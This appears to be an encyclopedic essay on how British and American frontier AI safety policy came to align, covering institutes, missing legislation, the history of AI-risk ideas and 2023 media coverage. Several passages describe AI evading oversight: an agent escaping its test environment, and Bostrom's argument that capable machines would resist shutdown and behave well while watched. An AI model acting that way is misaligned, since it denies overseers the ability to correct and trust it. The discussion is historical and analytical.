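# British and American alignment on frontier AI safety policy

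## What the two countries share, and how to tell borrowing from independent development

Alignment here means agreement between the British and American governments on frontier AI safety policy, not the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Since 2023 the two governments have often named the same dangers from the most advanced AI systems, in similar terms, and used similar tools to address them. Both relied on voluntary promises from the leading AI companies. In November 2023 both announced public institutes to test advanced models, and in April 2024 they signed a memorandum committing the institutes to work together, "with a view to increasing alignment over time", in the words of the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The origins of the British side of this policy agreement are disputed.

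### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to surpass them. One example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which British government scientists were testing in October 2026. The frontier models of 2023 stopped qualifying long ago. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. A chess program that beats every human player is therefore not frontier AI, because it serves only one purpose.

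Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered. The looser term "catastrophic risk" covers both.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines it more briefly, as "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", when discussing the protection of hospitals and utilities. Many people who fear extinction from AI expect it to happen through loss of control. But officials also use the phrase for much smaller events, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) escaping its test environment for a few hours. Two officials who both worry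 about loss of control can therefore have very different outcomes in mind, such as a hospital losing power or human extinction.

Framing is the choice of which AI harms to treat as the main problem, which in turn affects which remedies seem natural. Suppose an employer uses a large language model to rank job applicants, and the model gives lower marks to equally qualified people with foreign-sounding names. This discrimination is already happening, has identifiable victims and arises from one particular use, so equality law and audits of hiring software look like the obvious response. Now suppose the same model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. That capability is a hazard even if nobody has used it yet, so the obvious response is to test the model before release, guard it against theft and, if necessary, keep it off the market. Neither hiring audits nor bioweapons tests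 would reveal the problem the other is designed to find.

A government can treat AI as a source of bias and discrimination, as in hiring, or as a source of catastrophic risk, such as a pathogen. Both framings are accurate and a government can act on both, but the one it emphasises determines which risk gets money, staff and the minister's attention. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), dates British concern about catastrophic risk from around 2012, but finds that regulatory discussion in those years dealt with bias and discrimination. As late as July 2022, British policy was to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", which suits the hiring case much better than the pathogen case. Both framings are still in use. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan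 (2026), spoke of the "age of super intelligence" and of his ban on AI-made intimate images of women and girls. Four days before that speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

### The bodies that matter, and the law that neither country has

The central British body is the UK institute, the government's AI testing and research organisation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre works with the institute on incidents, and an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the Prime Minister. In the United States, the White House sets policy, largely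 by executive order. The US institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither the UK institute nor NIST is a regulator.

Neither country has a general law on frontier AI like the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The gaps it listed included a legal right of access to models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to halt deployment. The closest measure in progress is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause that, according to Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI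 firms* (2026), would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The clause could reach a developer indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre relies on its model. The bill is not yet law and returns to the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

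Members of both houses of Congress have drafted AI bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group thought too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

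This shared gap in the law is weak evidence that either country copied the other, since most countries have no such law. The two governments also differ. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to address risks.

### Three explanations

Britain and the United States may share a policy because one copied the other, because both took it from a common source, or because each developed it independently. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they compare societies. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a paper comparing marriage customs across hundreds of societies, and Francis Galton objected that some of them might have copied a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor, and so would not be independent cases.

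Britain may have imported its framing from Washington and Silicon Valley. British officials could have adopted categories from American documents, or American companies could have persuaded British ministers directly, without Washington's help. Britain has reason to sound like its ally. Most developers of advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, and Smith says Britain depends on access to their products. According to Narayan, British officials spent weeks in the autumn of 2026 working with the companies and the American government to keep the UK institute's access to models before release. The import explanation implies, for example, that Britain would have worried mainly about job losses if the Americans had.

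Another possible explanation is that Britain developed its view independently, from the work of its own scientists, philosophers, companies and civil servants, and would have reached it whatever Washington thought. The two governments could still have come to the same conclusions separately, because both were watching the same technology arrive. Ritchie and colleagues write that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 galvanised doubts about whether Britain's light-touch approach was enough.

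The common-source explanation is that both governments drew on one transatlantic community of researchers, companies and funders, so neither copied the other. Part of that community belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and has AI as one of its main causes. The movement is strong in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. If this explanation is right, both governments would have framed AI differently without that community, but Britain would have kept its framing even if the American government alone had changed its mind.

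These explanations can overlap. DeepMind is hard to classify because it was founded in London in 2010 and is still based there, but Google bought it in 2014. If its staff warn a British minister about dangerous AI, the warning could fairly be counted as a home-grown idea, an American import or the work of the transatlantic community. Choosing one of these beforehand therefore settles part of the answer. Different explanations can also hold for different parts of the policy. Britain could have recognised the danger independently and borrowed the remedy, or the reverse, and an explanation that was right for 2023 may not be right for 2025.

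### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on the choice. The table gives the result that each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Test | Britain imported its framing | Britain developed it independently | Both drew on a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said it first? | American officials or companies, with British officials following | British officials or scientists, or both countries separately | Researchers outside both governments, whom both then followed |
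| Do official texts share wording? | Distinctive American phrases turn up in later British texts | British texts have their own terms and categories | Texts in both countries repeat phrases from the same outside papers |
| Which people and funds carried the ideas? | American advisers, companies and donors with access to British ministers | British officials and universities, on British money | The same people and donors in both capitals |
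| What did Britain do when Washington changed course? | It followed | It held its line, or moved for domestic reasons | It held its line for as long as the community did |

Dates are the easiest of these to establish and the easiest to read too much into. A country that adopts an idea second has not necessarily copied it, and drafts circulate privately before they are published. It can also be hard to define the idea being dated. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that London host a global AI summit by the end of 2019, and in 2023 Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park. Ritchie and colleagues treat the later event as the fulfilment of the earlier idea, so by date the summit looks British. But the committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI, and in the same report it judged AI's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Britain proposed a summit early but only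 later focused it on frontier safety. A warning can also come well before any action. As Prime Minister, Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 of "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed straight away. The relevant date is when an idea began to affect funding, staffing or rules.

Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing, provided the words are unusual. Every government writes that AI brings opportunities and risks, so finding that statement in both countries' papers reveals little. Even a close match may come from a third source. The OECD, the Paris-based club of mostly rich countries, published principles in May 2019 saying that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. British representatives sat on the working groups, British government reports drew on the principles for years, and the United States also endorsed them. British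 and American papers could therefore use all four adjectives without either drafter having read the other's work.

Matching phrases in joint texts can also mislead. The UK government's summary of the memorandum refers to the "safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use" of advanced AI, a phrase that had already appeared in the title of the Biden executive order of October 2023. Borrowing would explain the match, but the summary describes a deal that both sides negotiated, so the match may show only whose draft the negotiators started from. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because a competent civil servant can adopt a foreign idea and rewrite it in the house style.

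Records of advisers, jobs and grants can show how an idea might have travelled, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A minister who already worries about AI will tend to hire advisers who share that worry, so the apparent influence of their former employers and funders may partly result from the minister's existing views. It helps to know whether the adviser arrived before the minister's views changed, and whether people with other priorities had the same access. Nationality is a poor guide to where an idea came from. Geoffrey Hinton is British, but he and his students made their decisive advance in machine learning in Toronto, and one of those students, Ilya Sutskever, became chief scientist of OpenAI in San Francisco. People who write the history may also belong to the field they describe. Ritchie and colleagues wrote theirs at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation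 with roots in Oxford and just the kind of body that the common-source explanation is about. They are well placed to know the story, but their position makes it harder for them to judge how much their own field mattered in it.

The change in US policy is the closest thing here to an experiment, because the supposed cause changed and Britain's response is on record. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on 20 January 2025. If British framing had depended on the White House, it should have shifted soon afterwards. If it did not shift, the import explanation is weaker but still possible, because Silicon Valley and Washington can disagree, and Britain might have been following Silicon Valley. Steady British framing would not help to choose between independent development and a common source, since both predict it, so that choice has to rest on the other three tests.

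A change in British policy would be ambiguous too. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, which had its own reasons to revise what it inherited. A country that needs access to American models may also change its vocabulary to please Washington while its scientists carry on as before. The UK institute dropped "Safety" from its name within weeks of the revocation, but four months before the US institute did the same. The name alone doesn't show whether this was deference, anticipation or a domestic decision. Budgets, staff and the list of dangers the institute tests for are better evidence because they are harder to change for show. They still need careful interpretation, because an organisation with a hundred specialists and a programme under way will keep testing for some time even if the policy behind it changes.

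## British and American ideas about dangerous AI before 2023

English writers worried about machines surpassing their makers well before anyone had built a computer. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would succeed man as ruler of the earth. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints his proposed remedy, which was to destroy them all. Butler later used the theme in his novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing had in mind in a 1951 lecture. Turing said that intelligent machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He offered no plan for preventing this, and it is hard to know how seriously he meant the prediction. According to *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing, he was dealing with people's emotional reaction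 to such machines, especially that of intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, turned the worry into an argument in 1965. He held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. His argument runs as follows:

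1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than any human.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, which can do the same in turn.
4. Intelligence shoots upwards in an "intelligence explosion", and people fall far behind.

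The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, because a series of improvements need not add up to an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, and each later one adds a fixed fraction *r* of the gain before it. The total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which never exceeds 2 if *r* is a half but grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. The outcome depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, devoted a long paper to this question in 2013 and called it an open problem.

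Good was more hopeful than most of the people who later quoted him. His paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument found its keenest readers in the United States, where he moved in 1967. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including the proviso about control. Yudkowsky's paper opens with the same passage but stops just before the proviso, which is curious because he did as much as anyone to make control the main subject.

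### California, Oxford and Cambridge

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later moved to Silicon Valley. Its original purpose was to bring about superhuman AI quickly. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be fatal unless someone first worked out how to control it. Good had mentioned docility in passing, but Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent machine would not automatically be docile. A machine pursues the goal its makers gave it, which may not be the one they meant, and a very capable machine would be good at stopping them from correcting the mistake.

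The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this line of thought to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. He had set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper while teaching at Yale. In 2008 Oxford University Press published a book he co-edited on global catastrophes, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals are largely independent. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating more digits of pi. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal once it was off. If Good's intelligence explosion happened as well, people might lose control before they noticed a problem. Bostrom argued that good behaviour in tests would prove little, because a sufficiently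 intelligent machine would behave well while it was weak and people were watching. This was his answer to the objection that engineers build systems gradually and would catch bad goals along the way.

American entrepreneurs soon began praising Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk was recommending it on Twitter by August 2014, and early in 2015 Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

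By 2012 it made little sense to speak of separate British and American schools of thought on dangerous AI. That year the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. Tallinn, who provided early money for the centre, had come to worry about AI through reading Yudkowsky.

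### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 but sought money in California. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel's fund became an early backer. Musk and Tallinn invested too. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

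The sale helped produce an American rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if Google did not build it first. That December they launched OpenAI, a non-profit that, according to Ritchie and colleagues, aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) for the benefit of humanity. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful about safety. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

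The founders of all three companies therefore knew the argument about dangerous AI and had decided to build advanced AI anyway. When such companies later warned governments about extreme risks, they were repeating what many of their founders and investors had believed for years. This makes it less likely that they invented the danger to impress ministers, though a company can believe a warning and also profit from it.

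### American money in British universities

American money funded some of the British research. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity near Boston that Tallinn had co-founded. That summer the charity awarded $1.5 million of its new research fund to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the Future of Humanity Institute almost $2 million in 2017 and committed about £13.3 million more in 2018.

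In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, gave £10 million to set up the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The centre studies both near-term and long-term harms from AI.

Bostrom's institute was ten years old and *Superintelligence* had already been published when the Boston grants arrived, so American donors cannot have given him his opinions. They paid for more researchers to work on a question he had already chosen, and without them the field in Britain would probably have stayed small. The donors' own outlook was partly British, because Oxford philosophers, among them Toby Ord and William MacAskill, had helped to start effective altruism, the movement in which Open Philanthropy found many of its ideas and staff.

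### British committees and ministers, 2016 to 2022

In its 2016 report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee drew repeatedly on evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. He thought Britain led the world in thinking about how to govern AI, and cited the Oxford and Cambridge risk institutes as examples. The committee also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and three scientists at American universities that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever".

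The two institutes, together with the Future of Life Institute and another group, had asked for a commission like the one that Mary Warnock led on IVF in the 1980s. The committee recommended something close to this, a standing commission on AI. It listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues needing attention, but left out the risk researchers' main worry. It also thought regulation of the whole sector premature. Much of what it took from Cotton-Barratt concerned medical privacy and the difficulty of explaining a program's decisions.

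The British government was further behind than the committee, which had begun its inquiry after ministers failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. The Obama White House published its own report on the same day as the committee, in October 2016, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Officials in both countries held much the same view at the time, and neither government had taken up the fears of researchers at Oxford and Berkeley.

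In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* gave even less prominence to those fears. It called AI's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence and proposed a summit in London. The committee received 223 written submissions, heard from 57 witnesses, and visited both DeepMind and the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge. It decided to concentrate on narrow systems, which do one kind of task, because there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. For that judgment it cited Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. British experts disagreed on the question, and the committee found the sceptics more persuasive.

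The peers did take one warning from the Cambridge researchers, who feared an international race in which countries would neglect safety and ethics. They wanted Britain to steer the world away from such a race, partly because they thought the United States was "unlikely to take this role", since the Trump administration seemed fairly uninterested in AI and a few powerful companies dominated the industry. They saw Britain as a pioneer of ethical AI, so it would be hard to read this as a policy imported from America.

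Even people who worried about extreme risks disagreed about the select committee's report on AI. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post from a British think tank, objected to the omission of superintelligence, citing Hawking as an authority. But Rees (2018), who had co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk, praised the report as "timely and balanced" in the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* and said that AI was still at the baby stage.

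Boris Johnson's speech to the United Nations in September 2019, published as *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), was mostly about surveillance, censorship and the power that comes with personal data. He imagined a fridge that beeps for more cheese and a voice assistant that spies on its owner, and his example of a bad outcome was an Orwellian state run by people. Ritchie and colleagues write that the speech brought the focus back to the most extreme risks, but the full text gives little support to that reading. Johnson mentioned killer robots in only half a sentence, close to some "terrifying limbless chickens" from synthetic biology, and soon declared, "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism". Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) reported laughter and baffled looks among the delegates. Johnson did invite them to a London summit the following year,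 but its purpose was to agree principles for emerging technology in general.

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was the first British policy document to clearly reflect the Oxford and California argument. The strategy said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The government promised to assess long-term AI safety across government and to work with defence, security and research experts on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

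"Non-aligned" is an unusual word in a government paper. It means that a machine's goals differ from those its makers intended. Researchers around Berkeley and Oxford had popularized this use of "alignment" during the previous decade, so whoever drafted the sentence had probably read their work or talked to somebody who had. Such contacts plainly existed, since Johnson quoted Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute, in another speech to the United Nations that same month, this time about climate change.

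Washington is a much less likely source of these ideas. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In its 2021 report the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Ritchie and colleagues, it wanted American industry, academics and civil society to unite and win a global race. It favoured caution about regulation and discussed export controls to keep sensitive technology from China. The main American document of 2021 therefore offered British officials a plan for beating a rival, which is close to the race that the Lords had hoped Britain would help to prevent.

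The British passage was still a small part of a long strategy and came near the end. Its two promises were the last of ten actions on governance, after technical standards and guidance on ethics in the public sector. The officials went straight from AGI to deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, which they described as risks "here and now".

Ten months later the emphasis had changed again. In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wanted regulators to concentrate on high risks "rather than hypothetical or low risks". A regulator could easily have considered non-aligned AGI hypothetical. The department listed some possible gaps in the law, including a lack of incentives for developers to put safety first, but it still favoured light regulation for domestic reasons. Ministers wanted investment and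 growth, and they wanted to use their freedom after Brexit to regulate differently from the European Union.

American officials were no closer to a policy on catastrophic risk. In October 2022 the Biden White House issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. A month before the release of ChatGPT, the British and American governments' views on AI were still closer to each other than to Bostrom's.

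### From British thinkers to British policy

Turing and Good did their early work in Britain, the best-known book on superintelligence came from Oxford, and DeepMind is a London company. The British government's turn to frontier safety in 2023 counts as an independent development only if thinkers in Britain reached their views without much American help and ministers got the idea from them.

Thinkers in Britain had a good deal of American help. In the half century between I. J. Good's 1965 paper and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Americans did much of the work that turned Good's remark about docility into a theory of how control fails. Bostrom's institute had Oxford's backing from the start and might have existed without the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it would probably have done less work on AI.

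It is harder to show that ministers got their concern about dangerous AI from British thinkers. The 2021 strategy is the best evidence that they did. Officials wrote its passage on AGI before ChatGPT and with no obvious prompting from Washington, so somebody in Whitehall had absorbed the argument. But the Future of Humanity Institute had been in Oxford since 2005, and its staff had been giving evidence to Parliament since 2016, while British policy stayed focused on bias, privacy and growth until the end of 2022. If the presence of these researchers in Britain had been enough, policy should have changed years earlier. The same objection applies to American money, which had been reaching Oxford since 2015 without changing ministers' priorities.

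## English-language letters, essays and news coverage in 2023

In the spring of 2023, British and American newspapers published warnings about AI within days of each other, often in identical words because nobody had to translate them. British ministers had mostly overlooked this kind of warning before then. Perhaps the two governments came to frame AI alike simply because they were reading the same things.

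When an American charity publishes a letter, a British newspaper can print it the same day and an MP can quote it in the Commons, all without changing the wording. A Danish newspaper can run the letter too, but someone must first translate phrases like "out-of-control race", and the translation may be milder or stronger than the original.

Journalists in both countries also rely on the same experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites earlier research on 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both countries. It also cites a count of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets, more than 200 of them written by one reporter, Cade Metz.

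Newspaper coverage is less directly linked to policy. The usual theory is agenda-setting, which the American scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as holding that the news media strongly influence which subjects people think about, but have less influence on what they conclude. It also cites British research suggesting that national media tend to lead the national conversation, while politicians and editors influence each other. Coverage of AI could therefore have grown partly because ministers had started talking about it.

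### Two open letters, an essay and a resignation

The Future of Life Institute, the American charity that had helped to fund Nick Bostrom's work, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, and the press reported it about a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to create AI regulators, require certification and make developers liable for harm. The letter ended with the hope of "a long AI summer".

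The letter came from an American charity, but its signatories came from several countries. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers had signed, as had Emad Mostaque of the London company Stability AI. Ritchie and colleagues also name the director of Cambridge's existential risk centre, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, and Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By 30 March the South African newspaper Daily Maverick had printed the letter under the charity's own byline, as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). At Westminster, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in a debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

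Hogarth made the argument in the Financial Times on 13 April, in an essay titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a machine beyond human control or understanding, which "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He wanted companies to spend more on alignment research and to cooperate rather than race, with some government oversight. According to a later column that Today in the Markets reposted, he also urged legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath, and proposed an international research agency modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The American site Longreads (2023) recommended the essay the next day.

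Hogarth's essay is weak evidence of independent British thinking, because he had signed the American letter a couple of weeks earlier and invested in AI companies on both sides of the Atlantic. It looks like the most British of the four events only because it had a British author, a London newspaper and a London setting. Two months after the essay, the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

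Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is even harder to assign to one country. Hinton, a British scientist who had made his career in Toronto, told a New York newspaper on 1 May that he had left the Californian company to speak freely about AI. American outlets such as Fortune (2023) immediately reported on the interview, and the BBC soon interviewed him too. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. In the passage Fortune quoted, he warned of "bad actors" misusing the technology, though within a month he was also warning of extinction.

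On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement was short enough for any newspaper to print in full, and the BBC reported it the same day. It also avoided the main difficulty of the earlier letter calling for a pause in AI development, because people who disagreed about what to do could still sign. Governments could accept the warning and choose almost any policy. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Rishi Sunak announced the summit soon afterwards.

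Three of these four events began with North American organisations or newspapers, which gives some support to the idea that Britain imported its framing. But people from Britain, Canada and the United States put their names to the warnings, as the common-source explanation would predict, and the American government wrote none of them.

### What the newspapers covered

British headlines grew more alarming. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023. The monthly number rose fivefold between January and May. They classed 248 headlines, or 37%, as warnings of "impending danger", and found them in left-wing, right-wing and centrist papers. Another 26% explained what AI was or how it worked.

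The "impending danger" category is broad. It includes one headline about robots taking people's jobs and another quoting Elon Musk on "annihilation", so the 37% is not the share of headlines about extinction. Data collection also ended on the day of the extinction statement, too early to include most of the response to it.

Ryazanov and colleagues studied British, American and Indian coverage in 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 sentences that a program had picked out as being about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of these sentences before the launch and about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from fraud and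 other specific abuses, and much of the rest from threats too vague for the readers to identify.

Columbia Journalism Review found that the American television networks CNN and Fox News covered the effects of chatbots on education and jobs, while one Fox host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon".

Two later studies give comparable figures for several countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 and kept the 12,385 that reported some harm from AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms into seven categories, five of which appear in the table. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an article can report several harms.

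| Share of articles reporting each kind of harm | United States (7,983 articles) | Britain (2,114) | Australia (561) | South Africa (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality and environment | 37.4% | 36.8% | 34.6% | 44.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 24.3% |
| Unsafe or unreliable systems | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.4% | 18.4% |
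| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

British and American coverage differed by little more than one percentage point in four of the five rows. The exception is misuse, which includes scams, cyberattacks, propaganda and weapons. Misuse was the leading concern in the British articles but not in the American ones, and Britain was much closer to Australia here, so British editors were not simply reproducing American priorities. The researchers could not collect articles behind paywalls, a gap that matters for Britain because the Financial Times charges for most of its journalism. The Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles.

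The table has no separate row for extinction. Its "unsafe or unreliable" category covers both machines that pursue their own goals and chatbots that get things wrong. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, counted existential risk separately in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries over the same period. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles, compared with about 25% for economic harm, 18.5% for deception and political manipulation, and 13% for discrimination. It appeared in 6.7% of North American articles and 9.0% of European ones, but the researchers did not report Britain separately. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o often put harms in different categories than the human coders did.

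Extinction was thus a minor theme in the press, which wrote more about scams and jobs. But average coverage may be a poor guide to what influenced British ministers, because an average over nearly three years can hide a ten-week burst of attention. A letter signed by the heads of three leading AI companies also probably counted for more in Downing Street than several hundred stories about students cheating.

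The coverage could also be similar without one country's journalists copying the other's. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence and shared ideas of what makes a good story may have pushed English-language media in the same direction, but they did not test either suggestion.

### Other countries that read the same news

A shared language does not seem to have been enough to produce Britain's policy, because other English-speaking countries did not adopt something similar at about the same time. Canada had better access to the argument than almost anyone, since Hinton lived in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, but it opened its AI safety institute only in November 2024, a year after Britain. Australia announced one a year after that. Ireland, as a member of the European Union, came under the AI Act instead.

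Canada is an imperfect test because its newspapers may have treated the subject differently. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study arguing that mainstream Canadian media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI, partly because the country was promoting its AI industry as a national cause. Canadian ministers also had less need for a new idea because they already had an AI bill before Parliament.

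The South African newspaper Daily Maverick printed the pause letter within days, but this evidently did not commit it to the letter's priorities. It supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles in Allaham and colleagues' six-country sample, and the South African articles gave more attention to jobs, inequality and the environment than those from any other country.

People in continental Europe could also read the letters. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Not to*, British and American stories about algorithms get good coverage there, while a scandal in one EU country rarely makes headlines next door. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Eleven, or 15%, were mainly about long-term risk, a category that included existential threats, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven. Max Tegmark, the physicist who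 initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears as an expert in the national media. The argument had clearly reached Swedish readers in their own language, but none of the 14 pieces written by politicians was about long-term risk.

Comparable evidence for France and Germany is missing. AlgorithmWatch tried to measure European coverage from 2013 to late 2023, partly to see what ChatGPT had changed, but the attempt failed, and *How Not to* explains why. The earlier French and English-language studies it mentions stop in 2019. Researchers have examined German coverage of ChatGPT, but apparently none have counted extinction stories in German and British papers by the same method.

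A defender of the shared-language explanation can reply that the media raise an issue and governments then decide what to do about it. Agenda-setting theory predicts this, and events in 2023 fit it fairly well. In June, while Sunak was announcing a summit, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose AI to its draft law. Canada, Australia and Ireland all attended the summit and signed its declaration. Even the British and American governments, which had access to the same letters, stressed different dangers that autumn. ITPro Today reported that Sunak was talking about humanity losing control of AI while the White House concentrated on bias, jobs and national security.

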